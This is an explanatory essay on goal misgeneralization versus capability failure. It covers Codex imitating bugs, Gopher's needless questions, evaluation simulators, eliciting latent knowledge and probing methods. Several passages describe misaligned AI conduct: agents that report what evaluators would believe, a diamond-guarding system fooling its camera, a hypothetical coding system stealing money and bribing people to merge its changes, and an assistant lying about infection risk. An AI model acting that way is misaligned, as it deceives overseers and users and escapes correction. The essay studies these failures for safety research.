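Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap. Even with no examples in the prompt, Codex did significantly worse than it was capable of.

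The gap grows partly because larger models solve more problems to begin with. With ordinary prompts, a version of Codex with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of the problems in one attempt, and a version with 12 billion solved 28.8%. If buggy examples made each model fail a quarter of the problems it would otherwise solve, the smaller model would lose 3.3 percentage points and the larger one 7.2, even though both were equally prone to imitating bugs. The result still supports the researchers' main concern that making a model more capable may not remove this kind of problem.

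#### Whether Codex could have written the better code

Chen and colleagues define a model as misaligned if it fails to give the output the user prefers even though it could give it and could tell when the user wanted it. Their evidence that Codex could write better code is that it did so after correct examples. One objection is that buggy examples might be so unusual that they confuse the model and leave it unable to write good code. Chen and colleagues think this is unlikely to be a large factor, because the public code Codex trained on contains many similar bugs.

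Codex also did worse than it could on prompts without examples, which contained no strange code that might have confused it. This too counts against the objection. However, correct examples may help a model in several ways, such as by showing it a useful technique. The comparison therefore meets the researchers' definition by showing that a better prompt produces better code, but it does not show that Codex had been withholding a solution.

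#### Whether Codex could tell which code was wanted

The evidence on this point is weaker. The buggy solutions changed what Codex wrote, though they can differ from correct ones by a single character, so something inside the network must have varied with the bugs. But the network may have represented only the bugs' surface pattern. A model that has just seen three loops end one step early may write a fourth without any internal state that marks such loops as mistakes.

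Even a model that recognised the mistakes would still have to work out what the user wanted. A user who pastes in buggy code normally wants working code, but a teacher preparing a debugging exercise might want more bugs. The experiment included no requests for more bugs. Chen and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that Codex could easily learn to detect an instruction to write correct code. The small benefit of the instruction only weakly supports that assumption.

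Another of their results suggests that writing correct code and recognising it are different abilities. Codex-S, a version they trained further on correct functions, solved 37.7% of the problems in a single attempt, and given 100 attempts it produced at least one working program for 77.5%. When the researchers selected the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average log-probability per token (a short piece of text), that program worked for 44.5% of the problems. Selecting by the model's own probabilities therefore closed only about a sixth of the gap between one attempt and the best of 100.

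This probably understates what the network could detect. A program's probability measures how likely it is as text, so a program containing a common mistake can have a high probability. Codex-S might have had a better internal indicator of correctness that hardly affected those probabilities. The experiment does show that a model can often produce a working program without identifying it as correct.

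### Gopher's unnecessary question

Gopher is a clearer case. When prompted to evaluate 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" Shah and colleagues randomly generated 100 prompts for each number of unknowns from zero to three and measured how likely Gopher was to continue with a question or with an answer. The instructions at the top of the prompt described a computer that can evaluate expressions with "zero or more" unknown variables, so they explicitly covered expressions with no unknowns.

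In other published transcripts, Gopher prompted the user for the value of 8 before evaluating 9 − 8, and for the value of 2 before evaluating −5 + 2. It gave the right answer once the user repeated the number.

Gopher also asked just one question in these cases, although every worked example in its prompt contained two, so it was not simply copying the length of the examples. Its behaviour fits the goal Shah and colleagues attribute to it, which is to ask at least once and then answer as soon as nothing is unknown. Following that rule requires some way of telling whether anything is still unknown.

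Gopher's arithmetic was imperfect, and in a problem with one unknown it gave −4 as the value of 6 + u after being told that u was −4. Researchers could test whether it could do the sums without asking questions by starting its reply with "The answer is" and checking the number that follows. If the number were usually right, a very small change to the prompt would have produced the intended behaviour, and Gopher would easily meet Shah and colleagues' capability condition.

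### When the evaluator can be wrong

Anyone can check Gopher's sums, and tests can expose many of Codex's bugs. But people also want language models to answer questions that people cannot check. Friedl and colleagues consider a model that learns to predict whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, all correctly. Later, the model receives code with failures too subtle for the engineer to find.

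The training labels fit two policies equally well. The model may report whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. Friedl and colleagues call an agent with the second policy an *evaluation simulator*. The two policies give different answers only when the engineer is wrong.

They distinguish honesty from truthfulness. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it states what the agent considers most probable. A football referee who relies on linesmen may honestly call a player offside when the linesmen have made a mistake. Nobody with the same information could have done better. A second referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes they took bribes, so he ignores their correct report. He is also honest, but his mistake comes from a false picture of the situation. One could add a third referee, who knows that a player was onside but calls him offside because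 his assessors will think so. Only the third referee is dishonest, and only his mistake resembles goal misgeneralization.

#### How mistakes in the labels matter

An invented example shows when training favours an evaluation simulator. An engineer labels 1,000 programs as correct or incorrect. One model always knows whether a program is correct and says so. The other, the evaluation simulator, also knows but answers with its best prediction of the engineer's label. Each earns one point for every answer that matches the engineer's label.

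| Engineer's mistakes | Honest model | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20, at random | 980 | 980 |
| 20, all on programs with the same recognisable flaw | 980 | 1,000 |

Random mistakes give the simulator no advantage, because its best prediction of each label is still the correct answer. It gains only if it can predict the mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent could learn to predict, every agent that maximises its reward in those conditions is dishonest.

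Perfect labels remove the simulator's advantage but do not rule it out. Friedl and colleagues prove this in four steps:

1. They define one objective that rewards stating the most probable truth and another that rewards agreeing with the evaluator.
2. As long as the evaluator is always right, the same policies are optimal for both objectives.
3. In some situation outside training, the evaluator is wrong, so the optimal policies differ.
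4. An agent that always pursues agreement is optimal in training and dishonest in the new situation, so training may produce it.

They conclude that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

The proof assumes that training is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally on the training data. Actual training often favours some solutions over others, as the experiments with colours, shapes and backgrounds showed. The theorem therefore shows that an evaluation simulator is possible, but not how likely one is. It also does not cover methods that examine the network's internal activity as well as its answers. The evaluator in this model has a correct picture of the world and errs only for lack of information, an assumption the researchers call overly optimistic.

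#### Two simulators with the same answers

The simulator in the proof has an accurate model of its environment, including whether the code is correct. It could answer honestly but pursues agreement instead. This is goal misgeneralization under Friedl and colleagues' definition. It probably also meets Shah and colleagues' definition, because a little tuning might be enough to make the simulator report what it already represents.

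Another model could give exactly the same answers with much less knowledge. It might learn which kinds of bugs engineers notice and label all other code correct. If someone rewarded it for finding subtle bugs, it would first have to learn how to find them. If it could not learn this quickly, its mistakes would be capability failures under Shah and colleagues' definition. The same mistakes would still be goal misgeneralization under Friedl and colleagues' definition if the model pursued agreement with the engineers optimally and the code contained enough information to reveal the bugs, because a much better policy would then be available.

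### Facts with no counterpart in the model

Friedl and colleagues' framework leaves out agents that lack a variable. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) discusses how a system's picture of the world may not match a person's.

Their main example is an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. The system then chooses actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of these actions may fool the camera while a thief takes the diamond. To guard against this, developers could train a second part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

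Christiano and colleagues compare two possible reporters. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video, so it is a kind of evaluation simulator. Both answer correctly in training if people can always tell what happened in the training examples.

They count a wrong answer as a failure of the training method only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model in some sense knows that it is wrong. The last requirement serves much the same purpose as the capability condition but is stricter. It would exclude a reporter attached to a predictor that had no information about the diamond, even if the predictor could quickly learn to track it.

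#### How the same fact can take different forms

The predictor may represent the diamond without having any internal state labelled "diamond". A person may think of the diamond's location as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country", while the predictor may record what is present at each point in space. A translator can search those points for the diamond and report which of the person's categories its location falls under.

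In general, suppose that z is the predictor's internal state and Y is the fact in question. If some function f gives

Y = f(z)

in every relevant situation, a reporter can in principle learn f. If two situations produce the same z but differ in Y, no function of z can be right in both, and no training of the reporter alone will change that. The predictor itself would have to learn something new.

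Christiano and colleagues argue that their predictor must represent the tampering to forecast what the camera will show. This is convincing if the tampering has later effects that the predictor also predicts correctly. In one of their cases, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. A predictor that forecasts the rip must keep some information about the screen. If the screen never rips, the predictor could learn only that the picture stays the same after certain actions, and it might then forecast every image correctly without representing whether the diamond is there.

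They describe three ways in which a system's concepts might differ from ours:

- It may use more basic concepts, such as atoms where people think of solid objects.
- It may use more general ones, such as principles about how ideas spread through society, without considering what any individual believes.
- It may use computations that no person would recognise as concepts at all.

They worry most about the third. They wrote in 2021, so their remark that much of what happens inside large language models is unrecognisable describes the models of that time. Their point about translation does not depend on that remark.

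#### Why a translator may lose to a simulator

Even if the predictor represents the diamond, training may favour the human simulator. Developers could try to prevent this by penalising complicated reporters. A direct translator only has to map each human concept to something in the predictor, while a simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. If the predictor is small, the translator may well be simpler.

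But the simulator's size depends only on how people reason, whereas the translator may have to grow with the predictor. To find a diamond, the translator might need to connect fields to atoms, atoms to molecules and molecules to solid objects. At some point the simulator could become simpler than the translator, and the penalty would favour the simulator. Similarly, the image classifiers relied on an easy background instead of a harder object. A model can then give a wrong answer even though it contains the right one, because the right one is hard to extract.

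#### Honesty without a concept

If the model does not represent the fact, it assigns no probabilities to the possible answers. Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty then does not apply, so there is no honest answer for training to reward.

Training can still reward an answer that people would give. Suppose a model has no concept of a diamond but has learned that people say "yes" when the camera shows a certain bright shape. It can answer correctly as long as the picture is accurate. If somebody replaces the diamond with glass, the model still says "yes". That answer is wrong but not dishonest, because the model has no belief about the diamond to contradict.

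If the model could learn the missing concept from a few examples, it would resemble the fast-learning agent and meet Shah and colleagues' capability condition. Otherwise, its wrong answer would be a capability failure. People who saw only its answers could not tell it from a model that represented the theft but reported what those people would believe.

### What robustness forces an agent to learn

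One reason to expect a capable model to represent such facts is a proof by Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. A causal model represents which things influence which others and how strongly.

The idea behind the proof is that an agent's decisions under many different conditions reveal what it must have learned about the environment. In a simple invented case, an agent bets on whether a program is correct without seeing it, and earns one point if it is right. The program is correct with probability p, which is greater than one half. The experimenter then announces that with probability q someone will replace the program with a broken one. The probability of a correct program is now

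(1 − q) · p,

so an optimal agent bets on "correct" only while this is above one half. It switches to "incorrect" at

q* = 1 − 1/(2p).

An observer who sees the value of q at which the agent switches can therefore calculate p. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, p must be 0.8. An agent that ignored p could not always switch at the right point.

An observer can infer a roughly correct model from the decisions of a nearly optimal agent. If the agent waited until q = 0.40, the observer would infer that p is about 0.83 instead of 0.8. This delay would lose the agent at most an expected 0.04 points per bet. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small losses, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to the loss. They also reconstructed causal models from agents' decisions in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables.

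The theorem holds for almost all environments that meet its assumptions. One is that the agent's decision does not influence the rest of the environment, which is reasonable for an agent that labels programs but not for one that moves through a maze. The agent must also do well under every probabilistic mixture of a wide class of changes, which is far more than any ordinary test of a language model requires.

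#### A model of what matters to which goal

The reconstructed model contains only the things that directly or indirectly influence the agent's utility, which the theorem assumes is known and fixed. If a programmer wants an agent to find bugs, and the agent still finds them well after every change in its situation, it must have learned how the bugs arise. But an agent whose goal misgeneralizes does badly at the intended goal in at least one new situation. The premise that it adapts well to every change is then false for that goal, so it doesn't follow from the theorem that the agent represents the intended goal.

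The theorem still applies to the goal the model actually pursues. Suppose the model aims to agree with the engineer and does this well under every relevant change. It must then represent whatever influences the engineer's verdict, including the bugs the engineer notices. The theorem gives no reason to think the model represents bugs too subtle to ever affect the verdict, and these are also the bugs on which the engineer's answer differs from the truth.

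In other cases the intended target does influence the proxy goal. The diamond's location normally affects what the camera shows, and therefore what people believe. A reporter that could predict those beliefs under every change, including changes in the diamond's location, would have to represent that location, even though its goal was to agree with people. Whether the theorem gives reason to think an agent represents the target depends on how the target and the proxy are causally related.

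The same reasoning suggests why a coin-blind agent could become very good at reaching the end wall. The wall's location does not depend on the coin, so an agent that pursues the wall may have little need to track coins. But in the version of CoinRun where touching the coin ends the level, a coin on the route would stop the agent before it reached the wall. An agent that pursued the wall under all conditions would then have to detect coins to avoid them. Applying the reasoning to CoinRun is only an analogy, because Richens and Everitt's proof does not cover agents whose actions change their surroundings. Friedl and colleagues mention a partial extension to such agents, published in 2025.

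They also discuss *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), in which Bellot, Richens and Everitt no longer assume that the agent's utility is fixed. The paper derives bounds on how an agent may behave in new conditions, but considers only proxy goals that remain statistically correlated with the intended one. Adversarial code can break this correlation. If somebody selects only programs that the engineer wrongly approves, an agent that agrees with the engineer will be wrong every time.

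Here, "must have learned" means less than "represents" does in discussions of a coin detector. Richens and Everitt show that an observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions across many conditions, but not that any particular unit or layer holds the value of a given variable. Friedl and colleagues accordingly write that such agents may represent the world "either implicitly or explicitly".

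### Looking for the truth inside the network

When a model's answers don't distinguish true statements from false ones, researchers have to look beyond those answers to find out whether the model does so internally. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) builds on Christiano and colleagues' approach. Friedl and colleagues cite it as an example of methods that predict a model's beliefs, along with activation oracles, a 2025 method that trains language models to explain internal activity. They also see a use for models with deliberately hidden knowledge, which allow a fair test of these methods because researchers know in advance what a method should find.

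The labels used to train a detector may be ambiguous in the same way as the labels used to train a model. Suppose researchers train a probe on statements whose truth everyone can check. The probe may pick up an internal state that tracks truth, or one that tracks what people believe, since both predict the training labels perfectly. Success on more statements that people can check doesn't show which one the probe found. To find out, researchers need statements that people get wrong but whose truth the researchers know.

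Christiano and colleagues suggest a way to produce such cases. A person operating the diamond's security system tries to fool other people who are watching, then labels what really happened, which the operator knows from having planned the trick. The same method could work for code. Chen and colleagues knew that their 30 altered solutions were wrong because they had put the bugs in, even if another programmer might have missed them. Researchers could train a probe on obvious bugs and test it on planted bugs that most programmers overlook. If the probe detected these bugs while the model answered that the code was correct, the model would probably have information about correctness that its answers did not reflect. If the probe failed, the model might lack that information, or it might represent subtle bugs differently from obvious ones.

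This would separate truth from what an average observer would believe, but not from what an exceptionally careful one would. Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter could learn to simulate a person who checks for every trick an operator might have thought of. That reporter would answer correctly about all the planted tricks and still fail when a machine exploited something no person understands.

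Philosophers also disagree about what it would take for a model to believe something, and Friedl and colleagues note that applying the term to AI systems at all is controversial. On a representational account, a belief is an internal state that stands for some fact, so a probe could provide evidence that a model believes one thing and says another. Dispositional accounts define belief by its connection with behaviour, so an internal state that never affects what the model does would hardly count as a belief, even if a probe could read the truth from it. The state might still matter for the capability condition, because a little further training could connect it to the model's answers.

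## Whether a missing representation makes it a capability failure

A model that gives a wrong answer may lack the information it needs, or have it and not act on it. It is similarly unclear which explanation applies to most of the agents that missed their targets. The table sorts ten cases by whether the target was in the input, whether the system could compute it, whether training produced a detector for it, and whether that detector guided behaviour. "Certain" means the answer follows from how the researchers built the input or the system. "Good" means an experiment tested it fairly directly, and "weak" means the answer is inferred from the agent's choices or from results in other systems.

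| System and target | In the input? | Computable? | Learned? | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent, moved coin | Yes (certain) | Yes (good) | Perhaps (weak) | Hardly, if at all (good) |
| Original maze agent, red line | In about half of levels (good) | Only where the line kept its shape (weak) | Unclear (weak) | Rarely (weak) |
| Redrawn maze agents, red line | Yes (certain) | Yes (good) | Often not (weak) | Mostly not (good) |
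| Mouse trained with cheese near the corner | Yes (certain) | Yes (good) | Yes (good) | In most mazes (good) |
| Decision tree, goal square | Only when nearby (certain) | Yes (good) | No (good) | No (good) |
| Agent following an anti-expert, correct order | Indirectly, through penalties (certain) | Probably (weak) | Unclear (weak) | No (good) |
| Waterbirds classifier, bird | Yes (certain) | Yes (good) | Yes (good) | Yes, with too little weight (good) |
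| Flight-booking program, number of daytime flights | Presumably (weak) | No (certain) | No (certain) | No (certain) |
| Codex after buggy examples, working code | Yes (certain) | Often (good) | Partly (weak) | Too little (good) |
| Gopher, nothing left to ask | Yes (certain) | Yes (good) | Probably (weak) | Not before its first question (good) |

The dispute is mostly about whether the system learned to detect its target, and the evidence is weakest on that question. Only the decision tree and the flight-booking program clearly lack a representation of the target. The program is a thought experiment, and the tree got stuck in its test levels, so it did not competently pursue anything else. The CoinRun agent and the redrawn-maze agents did pursue something else, but nobody has shown that they lacked a representation of the target. An agent could plausibly pursue a proxy goal skilfully because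 it has no representation of its target, but none of these ten cases establishes that this has happened.

### The case for capability failure

An agent's goal causes a failure if a better goal would have prevented it. The erased-coin agent cannot register the coin, so it would miss the coin whatever its goal was, and its goal did not cause the failure. The same is true of any agent that fails to pursue something it cannot register.

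The argument is weaker for an agent that has the coin on its screen but no detector for it, and that aims for the wall. A better goal alone would not have helped this agent, but neither would better perception alone, since the agent would have seen the coin and kept running. So the reasoning that rules out the goal as the cause of the failure would also rule out perception.

A second argument is that a missing representation needs a different fix from a wrong goal. In the original line-and-gem maze, shrinking the images erased the line in about half of the levels, and no change to the reward could have made it visible there. An engineer who is told that the agent's goal went wrong might revise the reward and leave the images alone. In CoinRun, however, moving the coin in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents. That change made detecting the coin useful and also stopped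 rewarding agents for always running to the end, so it would have worked whether the agents couldn't represent the coin or had learned the wrong goal.

Shah and colleagues' third reason for the capability condition is that it "more precisely identifies the situations that we are concerned about". Without it, the term "goal misgeneralization" might cover almost any competent system that someone uses outside its purpose. Suppose a user asks a chess program for a recipe, and it replies with a strong opening move. The program competently advances the goal of winning at chess, but the user wanted a recipe.

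But other requirements already exclude the chess program. Shah and colleagues want examples in which the model behaves well in training, and Ngo and colleagues consider only policies that act in desirable ways during training. Langosco and colleagues add that the proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal during training. The chess program never produced good recipes, so winning at chess did not correlate with producing them.

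A harder case is a delivery robot that learns to take parcels to their recipients, who in training always live at the address on the label. Later, a recipient moves house, and the robot cannot observe anything that reveals the new address, so it delivers the parcel to the old one. The robot did well in training and now competently does something its designers did not want. Without a further condition, this could count as goal misgeneralization, although no robot with the same information could have done better.

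That seems wrong, so the definition does need another condition. Friedl and colleagues' comparison with the best policy that uses the same observations would be enough. It excludes the robot but not a coin-blind agent whose screen shows the coin. The worry about overreach therefore supports a condition on what information is available, but not the broader claim that any missing representation makes a failure a capability failure.

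### The case for goal misgeneralization

An agent that cannot represent the intended goal can behave exactly like one that represents it but does not pursue it. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization is dangerous because the agent competently pursues the wrong goal. An agent can do this without being able to represent the intended one.

Shah and colleagues imagine a future system that writes software and learns from programmers' judgments of its work. Its goal becomes getting them to click the "merge" button, which accepts its changes, rather than writing features that work. Eventually it steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. By then it does not matter what its changes contain, so a system that could not tell whether a feature worked would be just as dangerous. Shah and colleagues consider the details of the story implausible, but the point about danger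 does not depend on them.

Another story shows how the dangers of the two kinds of failure differ. An assistant has learned to book restaurants for Alice's meetings with friends. It keeps booking them during a pandemic, although it knows she prefers video calls. When she says she doesn't want to get sick, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID. An assistant with no representation of infection would have made the same booking. It might even have argued for the restaurant, but it could not have knowingly lied about the risk.

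Whether a model can represent the intended goal affects how researchers can detect the problem. Shah and colleagues expect the worst failures to involve a model that tricks people. They note that a model has no reason to deceive anyone unless it in some sense knows that its actions are not what people intended. Researchers could look for such knowledge inside the model and penalise deception. If the model cannot represent the intended goal, they would find no such knowledge, and the model could still do damage. Calling both cases goal misgeneralization is therefore reasonable as a warning about behaviour, but it hides this difference in detection.

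#### Whether better perception would help

Ngo and colleagues warn that measures which usually improve generalization, such as a better model of how actions change the world, may be ineffective or harmful when the goal is wrong. Whether better perception of the target the agent missed would help depends on what the agent already pursues, as three imaginary CoinRun agents show.

| Agent | If it gains only a coin detector | If it gains only the intended goal |
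|---|---|---|
| Wants the coin, cannot see it, and expects it at the wall | Fetches the coin | No change, because it already has this goal |
| Wants to reach the wall and cannot see the coin | Still runs to the wall | Wants the coin but cannot find it |
| Wants to reach the wall and sees the coin | No change, because it already has a detector | Fetches the coin |

Only the first agent has a pure capability failure. The real CoinRun agent was probably not like that agent, because it kept running when the researchers let it pass through the wall.

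An experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests that an agent can perceive what it needs and still pursue a proxy goal. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, which destroy one monster each and are useful only while monsters remain. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and then played for 200 steps. Trained agents often destroyed all the monsters early, but this one kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples.

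Shah and colleagues list dodging monsters among the agent's capabilities, so its network must have detected the monsters. The agent could also see the whole grid. Its network may not have represented "no monsters left", but it had most of what it needed to do so. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, collected shields and apples much as the agent trained on 200-step episodes did.

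Better perception may affect an agent's goal more if it comes before training. Image classifiers relied more on a bird when researchers made it larger, so sharper images could change which goal an agent acquires. Once the agent has acquired a proxy goal, adding a coin detector only provides a feature that further training could use.

### Both labels at once

The second agent in the table has two faults, either of which would make it miss the coin, and repairing one leaves the other in place. The natural description is that its perception and its goal both failed. The ordinary meanings of the two labels allow this, although Shah and colleagues define them so that they exclude each other.

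The two faults may also be connected. If having a goal means favouring an outcome that the agent represents, an agent without any representation of coins cannot have the goal of collecting them. Its missing representation then guarantees that its goal is wrong, which is a reason to treat perception as the more basic failure. However, the default CoinRun training never made it useful to detect the coin or to aim for it. The training could therefore have caused both faults, in which case neither would be more basic.

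An agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests shows a mixture of goal misgeneralization and capability failure. Each chest takes one key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it did not need, which fits a proxy goal of collecting keys. Occasionally, it also spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. This looks like a perceptual mistake as well, and better perception would have stopped it without making the agent pursue keys any less.

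#### Rulers and tumours

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, argues that goal misgeneralization and capability failure are often hard to separate outside simple examples. The review draws on published work and interviews with six AI researchers. One example is a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to label pictures malignant if they contained a ruler. A system that has learned to look for rulers will predict malignancy poorly in more varied pictures. Hadshar concludes that a wrong goal may often lead to a capability failure, and that developers are unlikely to deploy systems that fail so visibly.

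Every misgeneralizing agent fails at its intended task. If that were enough for a capability failure, every case of goal misgeneralization would also be a capability failure, and the distinction would be useless. For the lesion classifier, the answer depends on whether its network could also tell malignant lesions from harmless ones, perhaps after a little retraining, and its mistakes with rulers don't show whether it could.

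Hadshar also writes that researchers can observe only a system's behaviour and cannot know what goal, if any, it has learned. This is true of most examples, including the best-known CoinRun agent, but not all of them. Researchers have found and edited the mouse's cheese channels, and Marton's decision tree has rules a person can read. Hadshar suggests that the distinction between apparent and actual goal misgeneralization may be misplaced, because a sufficiently capable system that behaves as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned in practice.

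#### A remedy for both

If one defect can cause both failures, one remedy might reduce both. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) makes this claim about agents that plan by imagining intermediate states, or subgoals, and then trying to reach them. Some of these subgoals are impossible. In one test game, the agent needs a sword and a shield to defeat a monster and cannot drop either, so once it has the sword, it can no longer reach a state where it has only the shield. About 3% of the subgoals one agent imagined could not exist in the game, and about 5% existed but were out of reach.

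Zhao adds an evaluator that estimates D(s, g), the number of steps from state s to subgoal g. It learns from the rule

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g),

where s′ is the next state and D is 0 once the agent reaches the subgoal. If a subgoal is out of reach, the estimate never meets that zero and keeps growing, so the agent can learn to reject the subgoal. For this to work, the evaluator must train on subgoals that the agent imagines as well as on states it has experienced. Adding the evaluator significantly improved the performance of several kinds of planning agent.

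Zhao argues that correcting false beliefs about what is reachable reduces both failures. Judging whether a subgoal is reachable is a capability, and an agent that judges better is less likely to adopt a bad subgoal. But the experiments did not measure the two failures separately, and Zhao says the work does not start from this distinction. The agents' final goal of defeating the monster was also correct throughout. The method does not correct beliefs about what is worth reaching. It also would not obviously help an agent that is blind to coins, because such an agent would not imagine a subgoal that involves one.

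### A matter of degree

The other middle position replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how much training would supply the missing representation. The quick-tuning test already suggests such a measure:

q = training needed to make the agent succeed / training needed to learn the task from scratch.

An agent with q near 0 has almost everything it needs, so it fails mostly because of its goal. At q = 1, the agent's earlier training gives it no advantage, so it fails for lack of capability. The flight-booking program would never learn to choose the fewest daytime flights, so its q is infinite. If ACE's last 100,000 training steps in CoinRun started from an ordinary policy, and their result counts as success, q is 100,000 / 200 million, or 0.0005.

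This position avoids an arbitrary threshold and fits agents that have partly learned a target, but q depends heavily on how one describes the task. Suppose an agent needs 2 million more images to learn to detect coins and fetch them, while a new agent needs 200 million to learn the whole game. Then q is 0.01, and the agent seems capable of fetching coins. If the task is only to point out the coin in a picture, the agent still needs 2 million images, but a new network could learn it from 2.5 million. Then q is 0.8, so the agent would count as nearly incapable of detecting coins even though it counts as nearly capable of fetching them.

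Large language models raise a different problem, because q's denominator is enormous if learning a task from scratch includes learning language. A model that has read ten trillion words might need another billion to learn a skill it lacks, and q would still be only 0.0001. Such a model would pass the test for almost anything it can learn, so hardly any of its failures would count as capability failures.

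The measure therefore works best for comparing similar agents on one clearly described task. It also measures how far an agent is from success, not whether the agent had a representation when it failed.

### Whether tuning reveals a capability or creates one

Shah and colleagues describe what quick tuning can make a system do as a "thorny question". An engineer can simply reset the flight-booking program's three weights, but the weights of a deep network have no obvious individual meaning.

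A small amount of tuning data makes it less likely that the tuning taught the network something new. Ten yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, alternatives, which is far too few to specify a coin detector pixel by pixel. But the number of labels doesn't strictly limit what tuning can create, because the images also contain information, and a network can learn from images without labels, as ACE did.

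A better comparison would be a twin agent trained on the default CoinRun levels with the coin erased from every image. The coin would still be beside the wall, so the twin could earn its rewards and learn to run, jump and dodge. Researchers could then tune both agents on the same levels, with visible coins in random places. If the original agent needed 100,000 steps to learn to go for the coin and the twin needed 3 million, the original's training with visible coins had probably left something useful in its network. If both needed 3 million, the tuning probably created the coin detector.

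Slow tuning is also ambiguous, because an agent with an excellent coin detector could still take a long time to discover that coins matter. If it is rewarded only for touching coins, it must touch one before it can learn from the reward, and an agent that always runs right may rarely reach a coin on a high ledge. Researchers could reduce this problem by starting the agent close to coins or showing it successful runs. The test would then measure what the agent can learn with help, so they would also have to limit the amount of help.

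### What a probe can find

A probe requires no change to the agent, so it gives more direct evidence of what the network contained when it failed. But a probe may succeed by learning to compute the feature itself rather than by finding it in the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a network's activity preserves all the information in its input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from that activity.

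"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" trained probes on ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. The probes had to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from those numbers. For a control task, the paper assigned every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and trained probes to predict that label instead. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed on the control task only by memorising which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

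| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the second is nearly as accurate on random labels, so its high accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank ELMo's layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

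For CoinRun, researchers could give each of the game's background pictures a random label and train a probe to predict it. If the probe learned these labels as easily as it learned to report coins, its success with coins would be little evidence that the network represents them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes this result, called low selectivity, as inconclusive, since the network may or may not encode the feature.

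Control tasks also have a weakness, because accuracy on them depends on the network as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on one such task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one. In CoinRun, a probe might fail to learn the background labels because the network had discarded information about backgrounds. The probe would then look selective even though it was no less able to memorise.

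#### Information the network does not use

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the information it reads affects behaviour. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled tests with artificial data in which a probe could accurately read a property that the network did not need for its task. A probe might likewise detect the coin in a CoinRun network just because the coin is a bright object on the screen.

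*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) more precisely separates the features a probe relies on from those that affect a language model's output. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many separate features, and ranked these by how closely they matched the probe and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Removing features that ranked highly on both measures flipped the output much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on, or the same number of random ones. Many of the features that made the probe accurate had little influence on what the model did.

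One would expect this pattern in the unused-detector agent. A removal that does change behaviour is harder to interpret. According to *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, a network did not need the removed information if it performs just as well without it, but a drop in performance does not necessarily mean the network relied on that information. The removal may, for instance, have damaged something else.

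### Whether failing to find a representation shows there is none

A low probe score may reflect a limit of the input rather than of the network. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) cites the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory which implies that no representation can carry more information about a target than the input does. In the original line-and-gem maze, a probe that located the line in only half of the levels might therefore have recovered all the information the input contained about the line's location.

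For the same reason, a high score would not by itself show that the network represents the coin. The activity of a deterministic network depends entirely on its complete input, so it cannot contain information about the coin that the pixels lack. *Before the Choice* (2026) therefore sets such research the aim of finding out how a network represents and organises information already in its input, and whether the network may use it. One way to do this for CoinRun would be to train the same probe on the raw pixels. If the probe did no better on the network's activity than on the pixels, the network would not have made the coin any easier to find.

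A probe may also be applied to the wrong layer or be too simple for the way the network stores the information. Interventions can miss a representation as well. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle both text and images, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. A probe that read a single direction in the activity of one important layer was right every time in Chameleon-7B and 73% of the time in BAGEL. Intervening on that direction had the expected effect in Chameleon-7B but no spatially selective effect in BAGEL, and removing a larger set of directions in BAGEL had no such effect either.

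The paper attributes this to the information being entangled with BAGEL's general capacity rather than missing. It recommends that researchers keep looking after a null result where a probe works best. If a CoinRun network stored the coin's position in the same activity it used for jumping, there might be no edit that could remove one without the other.

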